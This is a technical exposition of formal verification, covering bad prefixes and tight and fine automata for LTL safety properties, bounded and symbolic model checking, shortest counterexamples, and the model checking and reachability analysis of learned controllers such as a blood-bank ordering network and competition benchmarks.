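A formula that passes Sistla's syntactic test for safety is also not pathological, even if the test is widened to allow release, the dual of U, alongside G and X. The negation of such a formula contains only the temporal operators X and U, and a violating trace satisfies all their requirements after finitely many steps. A formula that fails the test may still not be pathological. Deciding whether a formula is pathological is PSPACE-complete in general, and the known method for deciding whether it is intentionally safe needs exponential space.

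### Tight and fine automata

A program can search for bad prefixes with a finite automaton, which reads a trace step by step and accepts it if it can end in a marked state. Kupferman and Vardi call the automaton tight if it accepts exactly the bad prefixes, and fine if it accepts only bad prefixes, including at least one from every violating trace. For G slow, an automaton that first accepts one step after the robot goes fast is fine but not tight, because it misses the minimal bad prefix but accepts a longer one from every violating trace.

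Tight automata can be enormous. In an example adapted from Kupferman and Vardi, a robot at each step either visits one of n rooms or receives an alarm. In the step after the first alarm, it must visit a room it has not visited before. A violation usually becomes visible in that step, when the robot enters an old room or receives a second alarm. But if the robot had already visited all n rooms, the trace is bad as soon as the first alarm sounds. To catch this case, a tight automaton must track which rooms the robot has visited, and there are 2^n possible sets.

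A fine automaton can wait one more step, and then it needs only a number of states proportional to n. It is nondeterministic, so it can follow several paths and accepts if any of them succeeds. It uses a separate path for each room to check whether the robot visited that room before the alarm and again immediately after it.

Starting from LTL makes the gap larger. If rooms have n-bit numbers, there are 2^n rooms and 2^(2^n) sets of rooms, but a formula whose length grows as n² can express a rule of this kind. In the worst case, the size of a tight automaton is therefore doubly exponential in the length of the formula, while the ordinary automaton that a model checker builds for infinite traces is only singly exponential.

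Kupferman and Vardi avoid the extra exponential by modifying a version of the ordinary automaton in which the states are subformulas of ¬ψ. This version can be in several states at once, and all of them must succeed, just as all the formulas in a tableau label must be true. Before the modification, it can accept a trace while carrying a formula such as G α forward forever. The modified automaton accepts only when no obligations are left, so it accepts exactly the informative prefixes. It is tight for intentionally safe formulas and fine for accidentally safe ones, and it is no larger than the original.

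Kupferman and Vardi suggest searching the system with this modified automaton first. If the search finds a trace, the system violates the requirement, even if the requirement is not a safety property. If the search finds nothing and the requirement is a safety formula, the program tests whether the formula is pathologically safe. If it is not, the system is correct. Otherwise, the program warns the engineer that the formula is needlessly complicated. The engineer can then rewrite it, run an ordinary search for infinite violations, or do the extra computation to build a tight automaton. Kupferman and Vardi left open how to rewrite a formula automatically into an intentionally safe form.

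### Fine automata for every safety formula

*On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, by Kupferman and Lampert, reports that formulas that defeat the existing constructions do come up, although Kupferman and Vardi did not expect to see pathologically safe formulas often in practice. The paper also shows that every safety formula in LTL has a fine automaton of only singly exponential size.

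For some formulas, changing which states of the ordinary automaton are marked is not enough. Kupferman and Lampert give the example of an automaton for (F a ∧ G F b) ∨ (F b ∧ G F a), where exactly one of a and b is true at each step. If this formula describes the violations, a trace is bad once it has contained both a and b, because the formula is equivalent to F a ∧ F b. But the automaton can reach each of its states after at most one step, and the trace might then repeat the same letter forever, which is not a violation. Marking any state therefore makes the automaton accept some traces that are not bad.

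One way to identify a bad prefix is to count visits to marked states. Let N be the automaton for violating traces, with m marked states. Let S be an automaton for traces that satisfy the requirement, with k states after removing those from which it can accept nothing. If N can visit marked states more than m × k times while reading a finite trace, that trace is a bad prefix. Suppose it were not. Then S could read the trace too. There are only m × k ways to pair a marked state of N with a state of S, so some pair would occur at two different steps. Repeating the part of the trace between those steps forever would give a lasso that both automata accept. N would accept it because it keeps visiting a marked state, and S would accept it because, for a safety property, S accepts every infinite trace it can read. No trace can both violate and satisfy the requirement, so the original trace must be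 a bad prefix.

The fine automaton consists of m × k + 1 copies of N, where m is the number of marked states in N and k is the number of states in S. It moves to the next copy each time it visits a marked state. If N has two marked states and S has three states, the seventh visit proves the violation. This method needs automata for both the requirement and its negation, which is easy in LTL because negating a formula adds only one symbol. Readers may find the resulting trace harder to accept than a witness, because the proof depends on the sizes of two automata.

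### How expensive are tight automata in practice?

The doubly exponential bound describes the worst case. Rozier and Vardi, in *Deterministic Compilation of Temporal Safety Properties in Explicit State Model Checking*, tested whether it rules out tight automata in practice. They used the tool Spot to translate each formula into an ordinary automaton, then removed the states from which it could not accept any trace. The remaining automaton gets stuck on exactly the bad prefixes. They made it deterministic, so that each trace has only one path, and swapped acceptance and rejection to obtain a tight automaton. A search that uses this automaton has to find a bad path through the system, but not the right path through the automaton as well.

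Rozier and Vardi wrote the result in 26 ways for the model checker Spin and compared them with Spot's usual output. They used 14 safety formulas from the literature, including slightly modified versions of Kupferman and Vardi's examples for the three levels. They checked these against artificial models, adding Boolean variables until the checks ran out of time or memory. They also generated 25,000 random safety formulas, of length 5 to 25 with two to six propositions, and checked them against a model with about a billion states.

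The new encoding, which made the automaton deterministic and as small as possible before the search began, was consistently the fastest. For the 14 formulas and a model with 34 variables, it took 122,663 seconds (about 34 hours), compared with 225,133 seconds (about 63 hours) for Spot's version. Preparing the automata and compiling the checks took 6.01 seconds with the new encoding and 4.53 with Spot's, a negligible difference. The improvement was smallest on a formula about a condition that has to last until someone presses two buttons at once. With 36 variables, that formula took 4,281 seconds with the new encoding and 4,607 with Spot's.

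These results show that tight automata can be practical, but not that they are better than fine ones. Rozier and Vardi excluded an existing tool that looks for informative prefixes because it had too many bugs, and they left a comparison with Kupferman and Lampert's method to future work. Some of the speed-up came from the encoding, since the 26 versions represented the same automaton but took different amounts of time. The gain was in search time, and the counterexamples for the random formulas usually differed in length from Spot's by only a few states.

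This kind of automaton checks only the safety part of a requirement, so engineers should also confirm that a formula is a safety property before relying on the automaton. Spot's documentation gives the example G(press → red U green). The monitor Spot builds for this formula never reports a violation when the red light stays on forever and the green light never comes on.

### The earliest proof or the clearest one

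Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor should report a violation as early as possible, and so should look for minimal bad prefixes. They consider monitors that look only for informative prefixes inferior, although they call this debatable. Such a monitor reports a violation of G(p ∨ X false) one step late and never reports a violation of G(p ∨ F false). One could reply that engineers should write only intentionally safe requirements, but Bauer and colleagues answer that no algorithm was available for converting other formulas, and that converting them by hand might be too hard for the user. They concede that a user may find it harder to understand why a bad prefix is bad if it is not informative.

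Reporting violations as early as possible takes more computation. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses monitors that rewrite the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. It proves, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that such a monitor gives every verdict at the earliest possible step if it recognises every remaining formula that is always true or always false. One slow way to recognise these formulas is to build automata for the formula and its negation and test whether either accepts nothing. Faster simplifiers miss some of them. For example, X a ∨ X ¬a is true of every trace, but a simplifier that looks only at the current step does not detect this until it has read one more state.

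A simplifier that does little computation can still report a violation earlier than a search for informative prefixes. After the robot's first fast step, the rest of the trace must satisfy dock ∧ ¬dock, along with the original requirement. A simplifier that detects this contradiction reports the violation immediately, while the informative prefix needs another step. If the requirement had contained XX dock ∧ XX ¬dock instead, the same simplifier might have reported the violation later.

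Francalanza and Cini (2020), in *Computer Says No*, argue that a verdict alone is of little use to an engineer looking for the cause of a violation, and that even the full trace leaves a lot of work. If a requirement has several parts, the engineer still has to find out which part failed and at which step. The monitor has often already computed this internally, so they designed monitors that return a proof with each verdict. They proved that the proof system is sound, but it is incomplete, so it can't derive every correct verdict.

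An alarm should use the earliest bad prefix, because a delay of one step may let the robot hit somebody. The robot can stop before anyone understands why the violation was certain. A report to a reviewer should use an informative prefix and its witness, because the reviewer can then check each step and doesn't need a quick verdict. For intentionally safe requirements such as the slowing rule, the same trace works for both. For accidentally safe ones, the monitor can raise the alarm first and keep recording until it has an informative prefix.

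If a requirement is pathologically safe, a violating trace may never contain an informative prefix, however long it runs. The reviewer then needs a proof that no continuation could have satisfied the requirement, such as a tableau for the remaining formula in which every branch ends in a cross. It may be easier to simplify the requirement and prove that the simpler version is equivalent to the original. Once a reviewer accepts that Kupferman and Vardi's pathological formula is equivalent to G q ∨ G r, one step without q and one without r are enough to show the violation.

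## Searching a model of the system for a violating run

Unlike a tableau for the requirement alone, a model checker also uses a model of the system, which for the delivery robot is the four-row table of moves. It follows the model and the requirement together, one step at a time, looking for a run that the model allows but that violates the requirement.

### Pairing the robot with its rule

A small automaton can track what the slowing rule requires. It is in the state "clear" if nobody was near at the latest step, and in "alert" if somebody was, in which case the robot must be slow at the next step. If the robot is not slow at that step, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there.

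The model checker pairs each robot state with an automaton state. These pairs, and the moves between them, form the product. The search starts from the robot at its dock:

| Pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| (s0, clear) | (s1, clear) |
| (s1, clear) | (s0, clear), (s2, alert) |
| (s2, alert) | (s2, broken), (s3, alert) |
| (s3, alert) | (s3, alert), (s0, clear) |
| (s2, broken) | the search stops here |

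Each move in the product includes a move from the robot's table, so the robot states along any path form a run of the model. The automaton states show whether that run has broken the rule. The only path to "broken" is (s0, clear), (s1, clear), (s2, alert), (s2, broken), so the violating run is s0 s1 s2 s2.

The search visits only five of the twelve possible pairs. If an engineer repairs the controller by removing the move from s2 to itself, the search visits four pairs and never reaches "broken". This proves the repaired model obeys the rule on every run, which the tableau could not show.

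A tableau can also search for a violating run if its nodes contain states of the model. *Combining Local and Global Model Checking* (Biere, Clarke and Zhu, 1998) describes a tableau in which each node consists of one state and a list of formulas that must hold from there. The rules break formulas down as before, but they check each proposition against the state immediately, and a step forward in time creates one child for every move the model allows. For example, one node has state s2 and the formulas near and X ¬slow. Because near is true in s2, the tableau drops it. X ¬slow then leads to two children, one with state s2 and one with s3, each with the formula ¬slow. The s3 child fails because the robot is slow there. In the s2 child, ¬slow is true, so the list becomes empty and the child succeeds. The path from the root to this child again gives s0 s1 s2 s2.

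The number of nodes grows at most in proportion to the number of states in the model, but exponentially with the length of the formula. Exponential growth in formula length is less limiting than exponential growth in model size would be, because requirements are usually short and models large.

### Searching for a loop

Finding "broken" is a reachability problem because the search only has to reach it once. A breadth-first search visits all pairs one move away, then all pairs two moves away, and so on, so the first bad prefix it finds is a shortest one that the automaton recognises.

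The docking requirement needs a different search because its violations are infinite. An automaton for its negation, F G ¬dock, starts in "waiting" and can switch at any step to "never again", which means that the robot will not dock again. If the robot docks after the switch, that path ends. A violation is a path that reaches a cycle of "never again" pairs, which the robot can repeat forever.

The robot has two such cycles, one at s2 and one at s3. They give the lasso s0 s1 (s2 forever), in which the robot never brakes, and the earlier example, s0 s1 s2 (s3 forever). Cycles of "waiting" pairs, such as the robot driving between s0 and s1 forever, don't count, because the robot keeps docking and the automaton never leaves its waiting state.

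Biere and colleagues find the right cycles by dividing their tableau into strongly connected components, which are maximal groups of nodes that can all reach one another. A component yields a violation if, for every eventuality in it, the promised formula also appears in it. The component in which the robot postpones F G ¬dock does not contain G ¬dock, so it fails this test. Tarjan's algorithm finds all the components in time proportional to the size of the tableau. The model checker then builds the lasso from a path between the root and a successful component, followed by a cycle that visits every node in that component.

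Many model checkers that store states individually use a nested depth-first search instead. An outer search explores the product, and each time it has explored everything reachable from an accepting pair (here, a "never again" pair), it starts an inner search for a path back to that pair. If the inner search finds one, the outer path becomes the stem of the lasso and the inner path becomes its loop. The inner searches share a record of the pairs they have visited, so the procedure takes at most about twice as long as an ordinary search.

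The same search can handle fairness assumptions. If the engineer assumes that there are infinitely many steps at which nobody is near the robot, a cycle counts as a violation only if it contains s0 or s1. Neither of the robot's two cycles does, so the model checker would report that the robot satisfies the docking requirement. The search does not check whether people in the corridor behave that way.

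### Asking a solver for a run of k moves

A model with 50 yes-or-no variables can have about a quadrillion states, too many to visit individually. Symbolic model checkers therefore represent whole sets of states as formulas, traditionally in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram (BDD). By 1998 these checkers could verify systems with more than 10^20 states, according to Biere and colleagues, but the diagrams often became too large.

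Bounded model checking avoids these diagrams by asking a narrower question: does the system have a violating run with k moves? Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006), in *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, express this question as a Boolean formula:

I(z0) ∧ T(z0, z1) ∧ … ∧ T(z(k−1), zk) ∧ V(z0, …, zk)

Here z0 to zk are unknown states. I requires z0 to be an initial state, each T requires the model to allow the move from one state to the next, and V requires the run to violate the requirement. A SAT solver either finds states that meet all these conditions, which gives a counterexample, or proves that none exist. In the second case, the model checker increases k and tries again.

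A run of k moves can show a violation in two ways. It may contain a loop, which the solver identifies by using extra variables to mark an earlier position whose state equals zk. Otherwise, the run must violate the requirement however it continues. The encoding ensures this by treating as false anything that must still hold after zk to satisfy the negated requirement, so the runs it accepts without a loop are informative prefixes.

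The solver finds no violation of either of the robot's requirements for k = 0, 1 or 2. At k = 3, the only run that violates the slowing rule is s0 s1 s2 s2. The same four states violate the docking requirement only if the solver also marks a loop from the last state to the one before it. Readers of the solver's output therefore need to know whether it marked a loop, because the states alone do not show which kind of violation it found.

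The encoding must also reject loops that postpone an eventuality forever, as Reynolds's LOOP rule does in tableaux. In a one-state loop where p is false, the next state is the same state, so a solver could set F p to true just because F p is true at the next step. A correct encoding adds the constraint that if F p holds at the end of a looping run, p must be true somewhere in the loop.

If the solver finds no solution at k = 20, there could still be a violation at k = 21. The search proves the requirement only if k reaches a completeness bound, a length by which any violation must have appeared. The repaired robot's product with the slowing rule has twelve pairs. A shortest path to "broken" would never visit a pair twice, so it would need at most eleven moves, which makes 11 a completeness bound. If the solver finds no solution for any k up to 11, the repaired robot obeys the rule.

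A bound obtained by counting states is useless for large systems. Biere and colleagues give the example of a binary counter, which returns to its starting state only after a number of steps exponential in its number of bits. They added a check that can determine when to stop the search, but it slowed the search, and BDD-based methods still tended to be better at proving complex properties. The strength of bounded model checking was finding bugs. Their encodings helped because they grew only linearly with k, while the original encoding could grow with the cube of k, and because the solver could reuse results from smaller values of k.

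### Turning a loop into a bad state

Some tools can check only safety properties, and users of commercial tools usually can't change the code. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) showed in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* how to check liveness with such tools by changing the model instead. The new model can save one state at any step, and a flag records whether the required event has happened. If the saved state recurs and the event has not happened, the model has reached a bad state that an ordinary reachability search can find.

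For the docking requirement, the flag has to record whether the robot has docked since the save. One run of the changed model looks like this:

| Step | Robot | Saved state | Docked since the save? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s0 | none | – |
| 1 | s1 | none | – |
| 2 | s2 | none; the model now saves s2 | – |
| 3 | s2 | s2 | no |

At step 3, the current state equals the saved one and the robot has not docked in between, so it could repeat that part of the run forever. Nothing at step 2 shows that s2 will recur, so the search tries both saving and not saving the state at every step. If a lasso exists, the search finds it through one of these choices. A wrong choice can't cause a false alarm, because the saved state then either never recurs or recurs after the robot has docked.

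This method turns a model with n states into one with up to 2n(n + 1), because each state can occur with any of n saved states or none, and with the flag on or off. The robot's four states become 40, and a million states could become two trillion. The number of rounds in a breadth-first search grows much less. If the longest shortest path between two states takes d moves in the original model, it takes at most 4d + 3 in the changed model. Each fairness assumption adds another flag, which can double the number of states again.

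Biere and colleagues tested the translation on the protocol that FireWire devices use to elect a leader when somebody connects or disconnects a device. On a correct model with four devices of two ports each, the search needed 36 rounds with the translation and 129 without it, but took 1,376 seconds instead of 357. On a version with a bug, finding the error and producing the counterexample took 644 seconds instead of 205. The translation was slower in both cases, but it made liveness checking possible in tools that otherwise couldn't do it, and its breadth-first search returned shortest counterexamples.

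### Shortest counterexamples

People have to read counterexamples, and a lasso of 340 states is harder to read than one of 100. The usual searches do little to keep lassos short. A nested depth-first search returns whichever loop it finds first, and most BDD-based model checkers offer only heuristics for shortening the result.

*Shortest Counterexamples for Symbolic Model Checking of LTL with Past* (Schuppan and Biere, 2005) defines the length of a lasso as the number of states in its stem plus the number in its loop. To find a shortest counterexample, the search must find the shortest lasso in the product, and the automaton must not make that lasso longer than the one in the model, as automata often do. Suppose a model has a single state that repeats forever, with p and q both true, and the requirement is ¬(p ∧ X G q). The model's only run is a counterexample of length 1. But one popular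 construction gives an automaton that checks p in one state and then moves to another to check q forever, so the lasso in the product has length 2.

Schuppan and Biere call an automaton tight if it can always match the shape of the shortest lasso. (Kupferman and Vardi use the word for automata on finite traces.) An older construction by Clarke, Grumberg and Hamaguchi is tight for ordinary LTL because each automaton state determines which parts of the formula are true. Two positions in a run with the same future therefore get the same state, and the automaton repeats whenever the run does. The construction is no longer tight if the logic also includes operators about the past, such as "p was true at some earlier step", because more has already happened on the second trip round a loop than on the first. Schuppan and Biere built a tight automaton for this larger logic.

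They combined it with the liveness-to-safety translation, including its quadratic increase in states, and compared the result with NuSMV's standard search and with SAT-based bounded model checking. Each run had a limit of one hour. The two methods that look for shortest lassos found the same lengths wherever both finished. Some of the results were:

| Model | Standard search: length | Standard search: time | Shortest length | Time with translation | Time with SAT |
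|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abp4 | 37 | under 1 s | 16 | 16 s | 340 s |
| brp | 68 | 15 s | 24 | 105 s | 3,171 s |
| dme5 | 344 | 1,533 s | 99 | 385 s | over 1 hour |
| dme6 | none found | over 1 hour | 119 | 926 s | over 1 hour |
| pci | 22 | 231 s | 18 | over 1 hour | 1,880 s |

The SAT times add up the searches at every length from 1 upwards, and the tool started from scratch each time. This overstates the time SAT needs, so Schuppan and Biere called their own method faster only if it beat the time SAT spent on the last length without a counterexample. It did so on the first two models, where SAT spent 79 and 1,005 seconds on that length. The pci row shows the opposite result, so it makes sense to try both methods. The following year, Biere and colleagues used better SAT encodings and also found that the two approaches complemented each other.

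A shortest lasso may still be a poor explanation. For the docking requirement, the robot's shortest lasso is s0 s1 (s2 forever), with length 3, but in it the robot also breaks the slowing rule at every step after it meets the person. An engineer who saw only this counterexample might repair the brakes and assume that this also fixed the docking problem. The other lasso, s0 s1 s2 (s3 forever), has length 4 and is still possible after the repair.

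Schuppan and Biere concede that a short counterexample is not necessarily easy to understand. They also note that the shortest lasso may not show the violation early, because it minimises the combined length of the stem and loop. For safety properties, a short bad prefix is more useful than any lasso.

### Searching many environments at once

The robot's table describes one corridor, but a bounded search can also leave parts of the environment unknown and let the solver choose them. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) does this for single-drone missions with an SMT solver, which works like a SAT solver but also handles numbers. The drone's mission policy is fixed, not learned. It takes the step that brings the drone closest to its destination, climbs when an obstacle is in the way, and moves sideways to avoid a no-fly zone.

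The drone moves through a three-dimensional grid, and its state consists of its position, battery level and mission mode, such as takeoff or flight. The environment contains one to four box-shaped obstacles and one to four rectangular no-fly zones, whose positions and sizes are unknown whole numbers within set ranges. The solver looks for an environment and a run of K steps in which the drone enters a forbidden position, runs out of battery, enters its failure mode or does not land at its destination in time. If it finds one, the engineer gets the drone's path and a map of the obstacles that caused the problem. If it finds none, the policy is correct for every environment in the ranges, up to K steps.

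One query used a grid 100 cells wide with two obstacles and one no-fly zone, and the ranges allowed about 11 trillion combinations of positions and sizes. The solver found a violation within 14 steps in 0.41 seconds by placing the no-fly zone across the drone's route. In another query, with two obstacles and two zones in different ranges, it proved that no violation was possible within 30 steps.

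Ul Ain and colleagues ran thousands of such queries on grids from 25 to 125 cells wide. They used "safe" ranges, which keep obstacles away from the drone's usual route, and "risky" ones, which put them on or near it. On the three largest grids, all 10,766 risky queries produced a violation. No safe query produced one on any grid, although a few timed out. The slowest query listed took 16.43 seconds, on the largest grid with four obstacles and four zones.

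These results show that the search is fast, but they are weaker evidence of how well it finds unexpected faults. In the 30-step query, the drone never goes beyond row 28 of the grid, while every obstacle and zone starts at row 38 or later, so a reader could predict the answer from the map. Ranges between the safe and risky ones would be a harder test. The model also keeps obstacles still and checks the drone only at grid points, so it could miss a collision that happens between two grid points.

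The choice of K also affects what a counterexample means. The drone must land within K steps, so if K is too small for the trip, every environment produces a violation. An engineer who receives a counterexample should check whether the drone flew somewhere it shouldn't or just ran out of steps.

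## Model checking a learned controller

The delivery robot's table lists what can happen next in each state, but a trained network doesn't come with such a table. It only maps observations to actions. Before a model checker can search for a violating run, an engineer has to supply three things:

- a model of the environment, which gives the possible next states for each state and action
- a labelling of the states with propositions
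- a description of the policy that a search can use, either as one action for each of finitely many states or as bounds on its actions over a whole set of states

Without an environment model, a tool can only check one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The tool searches all sensor readings within a noise range around that situation for one that makes the network drive forward. Tools for this task are mature, although their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. They return a sensor reading rather than a run, so the result doesn't show that the robot ever gets into this situation or that it then hits the obstacle. A policy can also pass the check at every step and still fail because small errors add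 up.

### Asking the network in every reachable state

If the environment has finitely many states, a program can run the network on each one to find which action it outputs. The tool COOL-MC does this starting from the initial state. It gets the network's action, adds every state that can follow with a probability above zero, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. Since the network fixes the action in each state, the result is a Markov chain, in which every state has fixed probabilities for the next one. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes the exact probability that a run of this chain reaches a bad state.

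*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a network that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, but ordering too few endangers patients. A state consists of the weekday, the stock at each of five ages, the pending order and a marker for the phase of the day. The network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and Gross trained it for 25,000 episodes.

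The full model has 1,684,220 states and 20,369,593 transitions. Under the trained policy, the search for stockouts covered only 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions. The probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps was 2.9 percent. This is a period of 100 days, since each day has one step for ordering and one for demand. The policy would pass a limit of 5 percent and fail a limit of 2 percent. The best possible policy for the same model has a stockout probability of about 3 in 10 billion.

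COOL-MC can also label each state with the action the network chooses there. A requirement can then refer to decisions as well as outcomes, for example by requiring the network to order something every Monday. The labels showed that the network never uses seven of the possible order sizes.

A violating path found this way is strong evidence about the deployed network, because the network chose every action on it. The path is a real run of the controller in the model, but it may not be one that could happen in the world. Gross took the demand figures from one regional blood bank in the Netherlands and cut off daily demand at 20 units, so the model excludes the most extreme days. The method also assumes that the network observes the full state, has no memory and always chooses the same action in the same state. If the deployed version picked actions at random, it would be a different policy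 and would need a different chain.

The size of the network matters little here, because the tool does not analyze its internals. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to language-model policies in small environments such as a taxi grid and a simulated stock market. The approach is limited by the number of reachable states, which grows quickly with every variable added to the environment model.

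### Why a probability bound needs a set of paths

For a requirement such as "the robot never breaks the slowing rule", one violating run is a counterexample. Suppose instead that the robot may break the rule within seven moves with a probability of at most 0.1. From the empty corridor (s1), it meets a person with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to its dock. When a person is near (s2), it fails to brake with probability 0.25. The three most likely ways to break the rule are:

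| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| s0 s1 s2 s2 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| s0 s1 s0 s1 s2 s2 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| s0 s1 s0 s1 s0 s1 s2 s2 | 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, or about 0.03 |

None of these paths exceeds the bound alone, and the first two total only 0.09. All three total about 0.12, which exceeds the bound, so the counterexample is the whole set. We can add the probabilities because no path in the table is the beginning of another, so no run counts twice. To keep the set small, a tool can start with the most likely path and add the next most likely until the total exceeds the bound.

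This works well for the robot but badly for the blood bank. With Gross's demand rates, even the most likely sequence of daily demands over two weeks has a probability below one in ten billion. A list of individual sequences whose probabilities add up to 2 percent could be far too long to read, so an engineer has to group them.

Gross found that in about half of all stockouts, or 1.5 percent of all runs, the stock stayed at five units or more until a single surge in demand emptied it. A manager watching for low stock would have had no chance to step in in these cases. When Gross changed the policy to order 6 units wherever it had ordered 14, the stockout probability barely changed, so the larger orders did little to prevent stockouts.

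### Checking a simpler policy

When there are too many states to query the network about each one, an engineer can build a simpler policy that imitates the network and check that policy instead. Marzari and colleagues list one such method, published by Carr and colleagues in 2021, which is based on finite-state controllers, small machines with limited memory. A 2022 method by Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez, cited in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), distils a policy and a simplified model of its environment with formal guarantees.

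To show that the network shares a violation found in the copy, an engineer has to replay it on the network. Suppose the copy is a decision tree and the search returns the run s0 s1 s2 s2. The engineer gives the network the observation from each step. If the network chooses the same action as the tree every time, it can produce the run too. If it chooses to brake when the robot first meets the person, the counterexample is spurious, meaning the real system cannot produce it. The engineer can then add that observation and the network's action to the data used to build the tree, and check again.

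A proof that the copy is safe has the same weakness, and it provides no run to replay. The proof applies to the network only if somebody also proves a limit on how much the copy and the network can differ.

The gap disappears if the simple policy is deployed on the robot. In Trainify, a 2022 method by Peng Jin and colleagues, the trainer divides the state space into finitely many cells, and the network chooses one action for each cell. If the result fails the check, the method makes the cells smaller and trains again. Kresse and colleagues point out that because the action is the same everywhere in a cell, the tool can run model checking without first analyzing the network's internals. A violation then involves the deployed controller's real actions, although the model may still be inaccurate about where those actions lead.

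### Propagating sets of states

A robot's distance and speed are real numbers, so a program can't check every state one by one. Reachability analysis works with sets of states instead. It starts with a set that contains every possible initial state, often a box that gives a range for each variable. It then bounds the actions the network can output anywhere in this set, and uses those bounds to find a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision. It repeats this for each step and also checks the states between decisions.

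The computed sets may be too large, but they never leave out a state that the system can reach. If none of them overlaps the unsafe region, every run is safe for the number of steps computed. If the set after some step also lies entirely inside the set before it, the system can never leave that earlier set, so the controller is safe forever.

An overlap with the unsafe region is much weaker evidence. Suppose the robot is between 1 and 3 metres from a person standing still, and at each step it drives forward by 40 percent of the remaining distance. It can never hit the person, because each step leaves 60 percent of that distance. But a tool that only tracks ranges calculates that the robot moves between 0.4 and 1.2 metres. It then subtracts the largest move from the smallest distance and gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 metres, which is a collision. In reality, the robot only moves 1.2 metres when it is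 3 metres away.

Splitting the starting range removes the false alarm. From 1 to 2 metres away, the robot moves at most 0.8 metres, so at least 0.2 metres remain. From 2 to 3 metres away, it moves at most 1.2 metres, so at least 0.8 metres remain. The drawback is that splitting each of several variables multiplies the number of pieces to check.

These errors also build up, since each step starts from the oversized set produced by the previous one. Manganaris and colleagues describe how newer tools reduce them by using polynomials to track how the network's output depends on its input, which plain ranges ignore. Most of these tools check only whether a system reaches a goal and avoids an unsafe region. To check the slowing rule, a tool would also have to record whether somebody was near at the previous step, as the product search does. A 2023 method by Hashemi and colleagues handles requirements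 beyond reaching and avoiding by building a second network that maps each initial state to a score, which is negative if the run from that state violates the requirement. Standard tools for checking networks can then search for a negative score.

An overlap proves a violation only if the entire set for some step lies in the unsafe region, because every run then violates the requirement. Otherwise, the tool must find a specific run that violates it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tools in a yearly competition do this. CORA first simulates random runs. If one of them violates the requirement, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, because rounding errors could have produced the violation. JuliaReach picks a single initial state and computes narrow sets around the run that starts there. A run confirmed in this way is a real violation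 by the network, provided that the equations describe the machine correctly.

### What the tools can handle now

Four tools took part in the 2026 competition, which used the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The table gives some results for the three tools that used the benchmarks' own controller timing. "Proved" means the requirement holds for every initial state in the benchmark, and "refuted" means the tool found a violating run.

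| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | no answer |
| Airplane | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |
| Double pendulum, controller A | no answer | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, controller B | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 1 s | refuted, 0.4 s |
| Navigation, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | no answer |
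| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | no answer | no result | no answer |

Refuting a requirement was quick because one bad run is enough. JuliaReach started the airplane from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven control periods. Proofs often required splitting the set of initial states. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial states into 1,024 pieces and still took almost an hour. For the navigation task, robust training used sets of states instead of single points, which made the controller far easier to verify.

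The systems in the competition are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers per network, and at most 12 inputs and six outputs per controller. Some robots now run on transformers and diffusion models, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as often beyond current analysis tools. Dividing the state space into cells would let an ordinary model checker handle any LTL requirement, but this scales even worse. Splitting each of the quadrotor's 12 variables into ten intervals would give a trillion cells.

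Two other benchmarks show how much a violation depends on the model. In the single pendulum benchmark, the network sets a force every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant until the next update. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller meets the requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as adjusting the force continuously and found a run that violates the requirement, but that run is spurious for the benchmark's actual controller.

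The other benchmark is an aircraft system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot can choose among several accelerations. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach both found that the aircraft stays clear of another plane if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always picks the worst one. The second result violates the requirement, which covers every choice the pilot may make.

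### Telling a real violation from a spurious one

The delivery robot's four-state table can produce a spurious counterexample. State s2 covers every situation in which a person is near and the robot is moving fast. Suppose "near" means within 2 metres, and the network fails to brake only if the person is less than half a metre away. The table has to include a move from s2 to itself because the robot can stay in s2 when the person is that close. A model checker therefore returns s0 s1 s2 s2. But if the robot always detects people at about 2 metres and brakes straight away, it never gets within half a metre of them while moving fast, so this run can't happen.

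Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is the standard way to deal with this. It repeats four steps:

1. Search the simplified model for a violating run.
2. Replay the run on the detailed system.
3. If the replay succeeds, report a real violation.
4. If it fails, find the step where the two part ways, split the simplified state there, and search again.

In the robot example, the replay fails at the second s2. The engineer splits s2 into "near, but at least half a metre away" and "closer than half a metre". The robot enters only the first of these from the corridor, and from there it always brakes, so the violating run disappears from the model.

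Replay is harder when the states are continuous. If a sequence of boxes ends in the unsafe region, its first box contains infinitely many possible starting states, so even a thousand safe runs don't rule out an unsafe one. The violation remains only a possibility until one unsafe run proves it real or a finer analysis proves it spurious.

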